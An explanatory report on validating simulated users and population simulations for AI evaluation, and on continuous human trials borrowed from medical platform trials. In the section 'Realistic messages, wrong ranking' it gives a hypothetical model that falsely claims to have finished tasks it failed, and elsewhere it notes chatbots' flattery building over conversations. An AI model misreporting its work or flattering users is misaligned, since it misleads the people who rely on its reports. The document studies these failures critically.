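Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same experiment with people and with simulated versions of them. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had described their values, written how they wanted AI to behave and rated chatbots' replies. In 2025, 530 of them came back to compare four versions of Meta's Llama model:

- the original model
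- a model fine-tuned on everyone's 2023 ratings
- a model fine-tuned on the same ratings, with an adjustment learned for each person
- a model with information about the person in its instructions.

The study had four rounds: one on any topic, one on the participant's values, one on a controversial subject and one on emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants wrote an opening message and saw replies from all four models. They then talked with all four for at least two minutes, without knowing which was which, and ranked them.

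People preferred the fine-tuned models. On a 100-point scale, they rated the personalised one 5.8 points above the original and the one trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points above it. They rated the model with personal information in its instructions 3.6 points below the original. The difference in how often people ranked each fine-tuned model first could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic details, values and wishes for AI. In one version, it read the four transcripts from the participant's own conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it received only the topic, held new conversations with all four models and then ranked them.

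To compare a simulated ranking with the participant's, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Four models make six pairs. Identical rankings give τ = 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the researchers also compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings.

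| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after new conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's transcripts | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

Ranking transcripts is easier because the participant has already chosen the subject and asked the follow-up questions. Researchers testing a new model have no such transcripts, so the relevant result is the one for new conversations, which was only a little better than chance.

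The simulation did much better on averages. The models' estimated popularity had a correlation with their popularity among people of 0.98 for new conversations and 0.99 for transcripts. GPT-4o also ranked all four models correctly after new conversations, but swapped the two fine-tuned ones when it read transcripts. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a high correlation is easy to get with four models when two are clearly ahead. The swap hardly matters, because people barely distinguished the two fine-tuned models.

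Random ordering also kept GPT-4o's large position bias from skewing the averages. After new conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in its list best 44.9% of the time and the last model best 7.2% of the time. People did so 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. If the researchers had always listed the models in the same order, the first would probably have won GPT-4o's rankings regardless of quality.

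The topics also differed, with GPT-4o tending to raise general policy debates such as universal basic income, while people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. People's messages averaged 7.3 on a 10-point scale of how natural they sounded, and GPT-4o's averaged 2.3. When people became more flattering towards a model, its next reply tended to be more flattering too, but when simulated users did so, its next reply tended to be less flattering. A safety test that relied on this simulator could therefore miss flattery that builds up over a conversation with a real person. Kirk and colleagues used a common but fairly basic simulation method, and note that more advanced simulators might do better.

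### Comparing whole collections of conversations

Judging simulated conversations one at a time can hide problems like these, because each may look plausible even if they are all alike. The framework that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026 compares whole collections instead. They took about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, had seven simulators attempt the same tasks, and measured eight properties:

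- message length
- readability and vocabulary
- writing errors
- what users ask for
- feedback to the chatbot
- emotion
- what users reveal about themselves
- what they seem to know.

Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while UserLM-8b wrote 90 and GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 2,102. Prompted simulators also gave more praise than real users did. On a scale from 0 (an identical mix of feedback) to 100 (no overlap), prompted simulators were 25 to 45 points from real users, and UserLM-8b was 7 points away. Detailed personas made simulators reveal even more about themselves, which made them even less like real users.

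UserLM-8b was the most realistic overall, but it had an advantage because part of the test set came from WildChat, the collection it was trained on. Its realism also varied by subject. For example, when asking for help with job applications, it left out the past clients and colleagues that real applicants mention.

### A test that simulation suits

A simulated user doesn't have to predict people's choices if the test only measures how the chatbot behaves. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Google DeepMind and Oxford, measured how often chatbots showed 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or trying to build a relationship. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 conversations with each of four models. Three language models from different developers labelled the replies,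 and a behaviour counted if at least two found it. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the chatbot's first reply.

The researchers then tested whether these behaviours affect how people see a chatbot. They randomly assigned 1,101 participants to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. Participants rated the first version 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. They were also more likely to describe the first version as if it were a person.

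This supports using the automated test on new models without repeating the human study each time. But the participants used two deliberately extreme versions of one model, whereas the four models in the automated test behaved similarly. The study shows that a large difference in these behaviours changes how people see a chatbot, but it did not test whether people would notice the smaller differences between competing products.

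### How to validate a simulator

Researchers can check whether a simulator produces realistic messages and whether it leads to the same outcomes and model rankings as real users.

How realistic a simulated customer seems depends on who or what is judging. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play the customer, using technical-support chats from a telecoms company. Human volunteers rated the best model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones, but a classifier trained to tell the two apart was right 97.7% of the time. It had probably picked up patterns across many conversations that nobody would notice in one. GPT-4o-mini was a worse judge than either the volunteers or the classifier. It gave its own customer messages the highest scores for coherence, similarity to the real reply and following instructions, while the volunteers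 found its conversations the least realistic.

Comparing outcomes requires people and simulators to do the same tasks with the same model. Matching averages are not enough, as these invented success rates show:

| Tasks | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 80% | 95% |
| Hard half | 50% | 35% |
| All | 65% | 65% |

The simulator matches the overall success rate but is 15 points off in each half. Zhou, Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping tasks by difficulty and averaging the gaps between simulated and real users' success rates. GPT-4o's average gap was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between different groups of people. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for how closely its communication style resembled people's, so a simulator can predict success fairly well even if it doesn't communicate like a real customer.

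The ranking matters most to anyone choosing between models. *SimulatorArena* (2025) measures agreement with people at three levels: single conversations, groups of conversations and whole models. PRISM-X shows why the level matters, since its simulator matched people's overall judgments of the models but not their individual preferences.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which users built things such as websites and games with AI agents. SimulatorArena's simulator best reproduced the ranking of nine agents based on real users' reactions (τ = 0.67), ordering about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents the same way. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more realistically but matched the users' ranking on only about 26 pairs (τ = 0.44).

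### Realistic messages, wrong ranking

A realistic simulator can rank two models wrongly if it is too easily satisfied. Suppose model A completes 70 of 100 tasks and admits that it failed the other 30. Model B completes 50 but claims to have completed all 100. Real users open the files and approve only finished work, so they approve 70 results from A and 50 from B.

Suppose that a simulated user writes exactly like these people, typing mistakes included, but accepts whatever the model claims. It approves 70 results from A and all 100 from B, so it ranks B first. Even if it notices half of B's false claims, it still approves 75 of B's results. It has to catch more than 60% of B's false claims to rank A first.

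Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe a real case in which a simulated user asked two agents for a video channel's name, description, logo and banner. One agent made the image files, while the other only supplied text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

The same team tested whether existing validation methods would detect such faults. They damaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to approve broken work or to favour one agent. None of the four existing methods detected more than six faults, and none detected the favouritism. The team's own method detected all ten, but they had designed it with these weaknesses in mind. Its measures of behaviour across many conversations missed the approval of broken work when the fault affected half of the conversations or fewer.

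### When validation expires

Validating a simulated user covers only that simulator and the models it was tested with. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the user. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user. If a provider replaced one with the other halfway through a series of tests, the agent would seem to have changed when only the simulated user had.

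Upgrading the simulator doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Researchers can instead freeze the simulator, for instance by keeping a copy of the publicly released UserLM-8b. But a frozen simulator's training data doesn't cover later events, which real users do bring up.

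Testing a new model can also invalidate the earlier check of the simulator. Suppose researchers validated a simulated patient with chatbots that answer immediately, and the next chatbot asks five questions first. Nobody has compared the simulator's answers to such questions with those of real patients. The simulator may invent a date when asked when a pain began, even though a real patient may not remember. Validation doesn't always fail when the model changes, though. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced their GPT-5.2 agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ranking of simulators by realism stayed largely the same.

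People also change. Among PRISM-X participants, daily use of language models rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, yet 92% still agreed with what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. A simulator's information about what people want may therefore stay accurate for longer than its information about how they use a chatbot.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every subject area to check the simulator's results against real users. This saves a lot of human testing, but researchers still need new participants whenever the simulator or the tested models change substantially.

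### When both models come from one family

Models from one developer often share training data and methods. A simulated user may phrase requests in a way that a related model finds easy to understand, or fail to notice a mistake that it would have made itself. These invented success rates show how that could decide a comparison:

| Simulated user | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| From A's family | 75% | 70% |
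| From B's family | 68% | 73% |

Each model outscores the other when the simulator comes from its own family, and their average scores are equal. A developer that used only its own simulator would conclude that its model was better.

There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is. *Lost in Simulation* found that the GPT-4o agent did slightly better when GPT-4o played the user than when Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. This may be because the same model played both roles, but one comparison can't rule out other differences between the two simulators. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro play the user in conversations with itself and with other companies' models. When they repeated part of the test with simulated users from other model families, the most common kinds of human-like behaviour stayed in the same order.

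Graders can introduce the same problem. Wang and colleagues used a Qwen model both as their simulator and as the grader for its training, so they used Claude and human judges for the final evaluation. The finding that simulators overact their personas also held with a grader from another model family, but the gap shrank from 0.07 to 0.03.

Using simulators from several model families can reveal favouritism, but it can't remove errors that they all share. Most assistants learn to be cooperative, so a simulator from a different developer may be just as easy to satisfy. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models from four families simulate survey respondents instead of chatbot users, and found that the models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Simulators that agree may therefore all be making the same mistake, which only a comparison with people can reveal.

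## Can simulation show effects across a large population?

Researchers use simulated users to study single conversations, and population simulations to study how an AI system affects a town, an electorate or everyone who uses a product.

### Why simulate a population?

Some harms are too rare for a trial to detect. Suppose that 0.10% of people have a mental health crisis in a given year without a chatbot, and 0.12% have one with it. Detecting that difference would take about 430,000 people per group, by the same formula that gives 385 per group for a rise from 50% to 60%. The total of 860,000 is roughly 11 times the number of people who took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments. Yet if a billion people used the chatbot, 200,000 more of them would have a crisis each year because of it.

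Other effects arise because people influence each other, for instance when someone repeats a chatbot's argument to friends who have never used a chatbot. This spillover complicates the analysis of a trial, but it is part of the chatbot's effect on society.

Some effects also take years to develop, such as a loss of trust in the news. By the time a trial had measured them, nobody would be using the model it tested.

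*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) gives the more general reason that a simulation is controlled and repeatable. Researchers can simulate the same decade twice, once with a chatbot and once without, which they can't do in the real world.

### Two rounds in a small simulation

In this example, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan are neighbours in a row of houses. The table lists the parts of a simulation of how a chatbot affects their support for a local tax.

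| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Agents with profiles | Four people, each with an age, a job and so on |
| Starting beliefs | Everyone's support for the tax is 40 out of 100 |
| Network | People talk only to those next door |
| Exposure to the AI system | Ana uses a chatbot once per round, and it raises Ana's support by 16 points |
| Update rule | Everyone then moves halfway towards the average view of their neighbours |
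| Aggregate outcome | Average support after two rounds |

In the first round, the chatbot moves Ana from 40 to 56. Then the neighbours talk. Ana moves halfway towards Ben's 40 and ends at 48. Ben moves halfway from 40 towards 48, the average of Ana's 56 and Chloe's 40, and ends at 44. In the second round, the effect reaches Chloe through Ben.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
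| Start | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Round 1, after the chatbot | 56 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| Round 1, after talking | 48 | 44 | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| Round 2, after the chatbot | 64 | 44 | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Round 2, after talking | 54 | 48 | 41 | 40 | 45.75 |

Without the chatbot, everyone's support would have stayed at 40, so the chatbot raised average support by 5.75 points although only one person used it. A trial with Ana in the AI group and Ben in the control group would have found a difference of 6 points, because the chatbot raised Ana's support by 14 points and Ben's by 8.

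Older simulations update agents' beliefs with formulas like this one. In newer ones, a language model reads an agent's profile, current belief and neighbours' messages, and writes the agent's new belief. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media* describes one such simulation, OASIS, which has up to a million agents on imitations of Reddit and X. The results are useful only if the agents' starting beliefs and updates resemble people's, and researchers have tested both.

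### Early successes

Two studies from 2024 had promising results with simulated people. In the first, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then received each transcript with instructions to imitate that person. The simulated people answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes, and took part in economic games and five experiments.

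The agents chose the same survey answer as the real person 69% of the time. When the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched their own answers only 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's main result, 85%. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71% on this measure.

In the second study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a sample of Americans would in each condition, then compared the answers between conditions to predict each effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. In the later, published version, *Large language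 models can predict results of social science experiments*, the correlation stayed high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just recalling results.

But the predicted effects were too large. A correlation doesn't reveal this, because it stays the same if every prediction is multiplied by ten. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among the agents. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reports a similar problem in 154 psychology and management experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size. Interactions matter for a population because the same chatbot may help one group and harm another.

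### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated version of a particular person, like Park and colleagues' agents. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested such twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and privacy. GPT-4.1 read all of each participant's answers to over 500 earlier questions about themselves, then took the new studies as that person.

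The table compares these twins with simpler simulations. An accuracy of 1 means that every simulated answer matched the person's own, and answering 6 instead of 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The correlation shows how well the simulation distinguished people who gave high answers from people who gave low ones.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
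| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Using the 500 answers instead of 14 demographic facts made the twins slightly better at telling people apart, but no more accurate. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

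Some of the twins' errors matter especially for research on AI. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, and found online targeting less intrusive, so a simulated public might welcome a new AI system more than the real public would. They also showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned about the classic result from its training data, but a model can't learn the effects of a new AI system that way because they aren't in any training data yet.

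Better information and newer models help. In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both the interviews and people's survey answers. In a check on 200 participants, its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and those of a simulation without personal information 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had found the reverse pattern. The participants matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time. However, the simulation overestimated experimental effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 when it had only demographic facts.

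### Do simulated people change their minds as people do?

A model that can reproduce someone's opinions may still fail to predict how they will change. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) isolated a single change of opinion. In the study, 391 people in the UK used a five-point scale to give their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then simulated each participant, using the same comments, a profile and the participant's real starting view.

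Five of the six models showed no significant tendency to err in one direction, but this doesn't mean they predicted individuals accurately, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Mini's average difference from people was only 0.01 points, but it missed the typical individual's final view by 0.82 points. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, missed by 0.64. The test was also lenient, because many people never changed their minds and the models were given everyone's starting view.

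The simulated participants changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most of the models produced too many neutral views. Their rankings of the comments were unrelated to those of the people they simulated, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. A simulation like this would be a poor way to find out which of a chatbot's arguments persuade people.

The models did much worse without people's real starting views. When they had to infer these from a profile, all six got the distribution of starting views wrong, and the final views also differed significantly from people's. In a test with three of the models, removing demographic and personality details had no consistent effect on accuracy. Researchers who want to simulate reactions to a new AI system would therefore need to survey people about it first, though an online survey is quick.

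*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to each other. In the original experiment, participants rated how strongly they believed a statement about a political topic, saw other people's ratings and could revise their own. They then chose whom to follow in the next round. The researchers had 12 openly available models play 341 of the participants in three rounds each, a total of 1,023 cases.

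The measure of conformity was the correlation between how far a participant's first rating was from the average of the others' ratings and how much that participant then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for one version of Llama. People chose to follow others whose ratings differed from their own by 0.95 points on average, compared with about 1.14 points for the models.

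Agents that conform more than people do and seek like-minded company less will probably reach agreement faster. A simulation of them could miss the small groups in which a false belief survives.

A model may also be a bad substitute for people if it recognises false rumours that they believe. Models that reason before answering gave the statements an average rating of 1.45 out of 4, while people gave them 2.25. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that these models were better at recognising the false ones.

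The team used only open models and short profiles, so stronger models with more information might do better. Within the study, larger models were not always more accurate.

### Errors over many rounds

A small error in the update rule can grow as the simulation continues. Suppose Ana and the other neighbours really move only a quarter of the way towards each other's views, instead of halfway as in the simulation. After the first round, Ana's true support is 52 and the simulated figure is 48, an error of 4 points. After the second round, the true figure is 61.5 and the simulated figure is 54, an error of 7.5 points. For Ben, the simulated figure is 2 points too high after one round and 3 points too high after two.

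Pohl and colleagues call this risk "simulation drift". Their models did reasonably well only when they started from people's real views, but after the first round of a simulation, each agent starts from a view that the model produced. Pohl and colleagues tested one update at a time, so they didn't measure how fast the errors would build up. Proma and colleagues treated every round as a separate case, partly to keep mistakes from carrying over. That is sensible when testing a model, but a ten-year simulation can't return to real people's views after every round.

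### Why more agents don't remove bias

An estimate can be wrong because of chance or because of bias. Chance matters less as a sample grows, since unusual people on one side balance those on the other. Bias stays the same if every agent has it:

(typical error)² = bias² + (spread² ÷ number of people or agents)

Peng and colleagues' twins differed from people's average answers by about 0.35 standard deviations. The next table treats this whole difference as bias and uses an assumed standard deviation of 1 for both people's and twins' answers.

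| Sample size | Typical error with randomly chosen people | Typical error with digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.35 |

Going from 10,000 twins to a million makes almost no difference. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average was about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people.

Some bias disappears when researchers compare two conditions. If simulated people are 10 points too favourable towards a tax both with and without a chatbot, the difference between the conditions is still correct. But the inflated effects in Park and colleagues' experiments show that differences can be biased too. For the rare harm described earlier, an error of 0.02 percentage points in the difference could hide the whole increase or double it, however many agents the simulation had.

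### Too little variety

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes in Peng and colleagues' study. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, likewise reports that simulated survey respondents make some answers look nearly universal, and that they exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. In a simulated population, groups can therefore differ too much while the people within each group differ too little.

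Newer simulations are getting better at reproducing differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that got the direction of these differences right 84.3% of the time, a modest improvement on the 76.8% achieved by a much simpler statistical model based on demographics.

Too little variety within simulated groups is a serious problem for studying rare harms, which often affect unusual people. Suppose that vulnerability to a chatbot follows a normal distribution and that the chatbot harms the most vulnerable 0.10%, who are at least 3.09 standard deviations above the average. In Park and colleagues' revised study, simulated survey answers had 87% of the real spread when the agents were given the fullest information, and 70% when they were given only demographic facts. If simulated vulnerability also had 87% of the real spread, the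 same threshold would be 3.09 ÷ 0.87 = 3.55 simulated standard deviations above the average, so far fewer agents would cross it.

| Spread of vulnerability | Share above the threshold | Harmed per million |
|---|---|---|
| Real population | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 87% of the real spread | 0.019% | 190 |
| 70% of the real spread | 0.0005% | 5 |

Even the better simulation would miss about four fifths of the people harmed. Rare harms are therefore among the effects a population simulation is least likely to capture accurately, even though they are a reason to want one. Records of real use are a more promising place to look for rare harms.

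### Will larger models solve this?

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested whether simulation improves as models grow. They first used 85 small models with the same design and training text but different amounts of training compute, and then 35 larger open models. Each model did three tasks:

- predict how demographic groups in 17 countries and regions answered the World Values Survey
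- predict people's choices in psychology experiments
- predict Americans' survey answers in 2019 from their answers since 1986.

The small models' error fell steadily on all three tasks as compute increased. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 97% of the variation for the psychology experiments, 88% for the predictions over time and 85% for the survey of values. This is good evidence that much of the problem will shrink without anyone working on it specifically.

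However, the rate of improvement varies a lot between tasks. In one psychology experiment, Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy from 72% to 90% would take about 40 times as much compute. For the predictions over time, the best model they tested had an accuracy of 65%. They estimate that another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much compute, and that accuracy would never exceed about 77%. Scaling therefore helps least with predicting slow changes in people's lives, which is another main reason to simulate a population.

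They expect that scaling alone won't improve performance on at least a third of the psychology tasks, including some that involve attitudes to risk. Progress also depends on whom a model simulates. Models' general ability explained 60% of the differences in how well they predicted Canadians' answers, but only 6% for Pakistanis, who appear much less in the training data. An AI company could release a far better model that still simulates many of its users poorly.

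The tasks were all multiple choice and simulated one person at a time, so the study doesn't show whether larger models would make a network of agents more realistic. It also used models that hadn't been through post-training. Most chatbots have, and post-training tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers.

### Nothing to check the forecast against

A weather forecast can be checked the next day, but a simulation of how a chatbot will affect trust in the news over ten years can't be checked until those ten years have passed. Even then, a survey can measure trust only in the society that used the chatbot. To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers would also need a control group, as in a trial, but there is no second society without the chatbot to serve as one.

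Recht (2026) distinguishes measurements from forecasts in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a skeptical post on simulated survey respondents. Recht does not object to predicting an election without talking to voters, because the ballots will eventually show whether the method works. An estimate of what people think today is harder to check, because there is no later count to compare it with. Estimates of an AI system's long-term effect are hard to check for the same reason, and the effect also lies in the future.

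Researchers can instead test a simulation on past events, but a language model may have read about them. GPT-4's successful predictions of unpublished experiments avoid this problem, but those were survey experiments on individuals, and the correlation was lower for a second collection of 15 megastudies. Passing such tests shows that a simulation can predict short-term reactions, but the tests don't check the assumptions it needs about how those reactions spread and accumulate.

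### The case for using simulations anyway

Defenders of simulation mostly accept these limits. Anthis, a researcher optimistic about the method, told Stanford University (2025) that "we need social science tools like simulations that can keep pace" with changes in technology and society. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* lists uses such as testing assumptions cheaply, running pilot studies and estimating how many participants a study needs, but it also says simulated answers can be biased, sycophantic and too uniform.

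Screening ideas is the safest of these uses. Suppose a team has 50 ideas for a warning label on AI-generated news but can test only five on people. If a simulation is even moderately good at picking the best ones, the team will probably find a better label than it would by choosing five at random. The simulation's mistakes do limited damage because the team still tests the chosen labels on people.

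Using simulation to estimate sample sizes is riskier. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if a simulation makes the effect 4.9 times too large, researchers who rely on it will recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people they need, or 100 for a trial that needs 2,400. Park and colleagues warn of this problem themselves.

Simulation can also compare interventions before anyone is exposed to them. *PolicySim* (2026) describes a system for testing a social media platform's policies for recommending posts or limiting their reach. Platforms usually compare such policies with A/B tests, which show different versions to real users and can expose them to a harmful one. A simulation can rank interventions correctly even if its effect sizes are wrong, as long as the errors are similar for each option. For example, if two labels reduce belief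 in a false story by 3 and 2 points, and the simulation makes both effects five times too large, the simulated reductions will be 15 and 10 points, and the more effective label will still rank first.

The ranking can be wrong if the errors differ between labels. Suppose the first label gives facts, while the second shows how many other people doubt the story. Because the agents conform too much, the second label's simulated effect might be ten times too large. The simulated effects would then be 15 points for the first label and 20 for the second, so the less effective label would rank higher.

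Missing a real effect is more serious in safety testing than in choosing a label, where a team that overlooks a good option loses little. If a simulation wrongly finds no sign that a chatbot spreads a dangerous belief, and the developer therefore runs no human study, nobody may notice the mistake until the chatbot is in use.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, separately from confirmatory research, which tests them. Ziems and colleagues recommend simulated surveys for pilot studies of populations that are well represented in the training data, and advise caution with others. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody should simulate a population without its participation, or use the results for consequential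 decisions without clear rules on how developers build and validate the simulation.

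## Can human studies be run continuously?

Simulations can't yet replace human participants, but researchers could stop building every human study from scratch. METR's Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, proposes in-depth trials about twice a year. Developers would run benchmarks on every new model, and each trial would show whether the scores still matched what people could do with AI.

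At the past year's rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would release about six flagship models between one trial and the next. Righetti accepts that gap only where a release is reversible. If a trial finds that a model helps novices with dangerous work, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the model's safeguards, but a developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can't recall the copies. Righetti also doesn't accept the gap where even a few months of higher risk would be intolerable.

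In a footnote, Righetti suggests running a "continuous" trial during periods when policymakers need evidence all the time. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and observe how they perform as new models come out. Medical researchers have run trials of this kind for more than a decade.

### Platform trials in medicine

A platform trial tests several treatments under one standing protocol, or trial plan. Researchers can add or drop treatments while keeping the same staff, hospitals and recruitment. Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, point out that treatments can also share a control group, which reduces the number of patients needed. With 100 people per group, separate trials of three treatments need 600 people, while a platform trial of all three at once needs 400.

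RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments, shows how quickly a human study can produce results. According to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, researchers began recruiting on 19 March 2020, initially to test four drugs, and had randomized 11,303 patients by 8 June. On 16 June, 89 days after they started, they announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths, mainly among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

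By then they had added another drug, tocilizumab. Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *Tocilizumab in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, report on 4,116 patients who joined this comparison at 131 sites between April 2020 and January 2021. Within 28 days, 31% of those assigned to tocilizumab had died, compared with 35% of those assigned to usual care. A separate trial of tocilizumab would first have had to sign up the hospitals.

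Researchers also need a rule for dropping treatments. *Flexible trial design in practice* describes the one used in STAMPEDE, a British trial of treatments for prostate cancer. At planned points, the researchers compare each treatment with the control group and stop recruiting to any that shows too little benefit. The benefit required rises at each check. By 2019, they had recruited over 10,000 patients, added five comparisons and closed two early, according to *Changing platforms without stopping the train* (Hague, Townsend and colleagues, 2019). Each addition required new forms, database changes and staff training while the older comparisons continued, so a trial that runs continuously needs a permanent team.

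### Why earlier control groups may not be comparable

When a trial adds a treatment partway through, it already has control patients who enrolled earlier. Statisticians call these patients non-concurrent controls. Using their data requires no extra recruitment, but conditions may have changed since they enrolled. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* lists changes in standard care and in who enrolls, as well as outside events such as a pandemic.

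RECOVERY's dexamethasone result changed the standard care that its own later patients received. In the tocilizumab comparison, 82% of all patients were taking steroids when they joined, but among those who joined after the dexamethasone announcement, 97% were. This didn't bias the result, because the trial randomly assigned patients to tocilizumab or usual care throughout, and 82% of each group were taking steroids. If the researchers had compared late tocilizumab patients with early control patients, they would have credited tocilizumab with some of the lives that steroids saved.

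Control groups in AI trials may change just as quickly. Suppose people without the AI system average 50 points in spring and 56 in autumn, because search engines have added better AI summaries. A model added to the trial in autumn raises its users' average to 62.

| Control group | Control average | Estimated effect of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn only | 56 | 6 |
| Spring and autumn, equally mixed | 53 | 9 |
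| Spring only | 50 | 12 |

The first estimate correctly measures what the model adds in autumn. Bofill Roig and colleagues describe several ways to use older controls more safely. Researchers can test whether the two control groups differ and combine them if they don't, give the older group less weight, or estimate the trend over time with a regression. The test can easily miss a 6-point difference in a small trial, and a regression can give the wrong answer if the trend affects some groups more than others. Of the 37 American and European drug guidelines Bofill Roig and colleagues reviewed, 30 warned that older controls might not be comparable.

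STAMPEDE's researchers compare each new treatment only with control patients recruited at the same time. An AI trial that followed this rule would have to keep finding people willing to work without AI, which METR (2026) could no longer do reliably with programmers.

### What a permanent AI trial would need

A permanent trial can test a new model properly only if enough people use it before the next one replaces it:

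people per group = people per day × days each model stays in the trial ÷ number of groups

Suppose the trial always has three groups (the newest model, the previous one and no AI) and each model stays for 60 days. An online study that recruits 20 people a day would have 400 per group, enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one. Active Site's laboratory handled 153 people in eight weeks, or about 2.7 a day, which would give only 55 per group. Its participants needed all eight weeks to finish, and OpenAI and Anthropic would release about two more flagships in that time. A standing protocol saves the months of preparation, but it can't shorten the task.

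**Model snapshots.** The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed want providers to guarantee a fixed version of the model for the length of a study, and to give identifiers for both the model and the system's settings. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested the chatbot of Mistral, a French AI company, for 30 days. Halfway through the test, in September 2026, Mistral began moving accounts to a new interface. The chatbot's scores and stated confidence fell on the day the researchers' account changed and stayed at the new level for the rest of the test.

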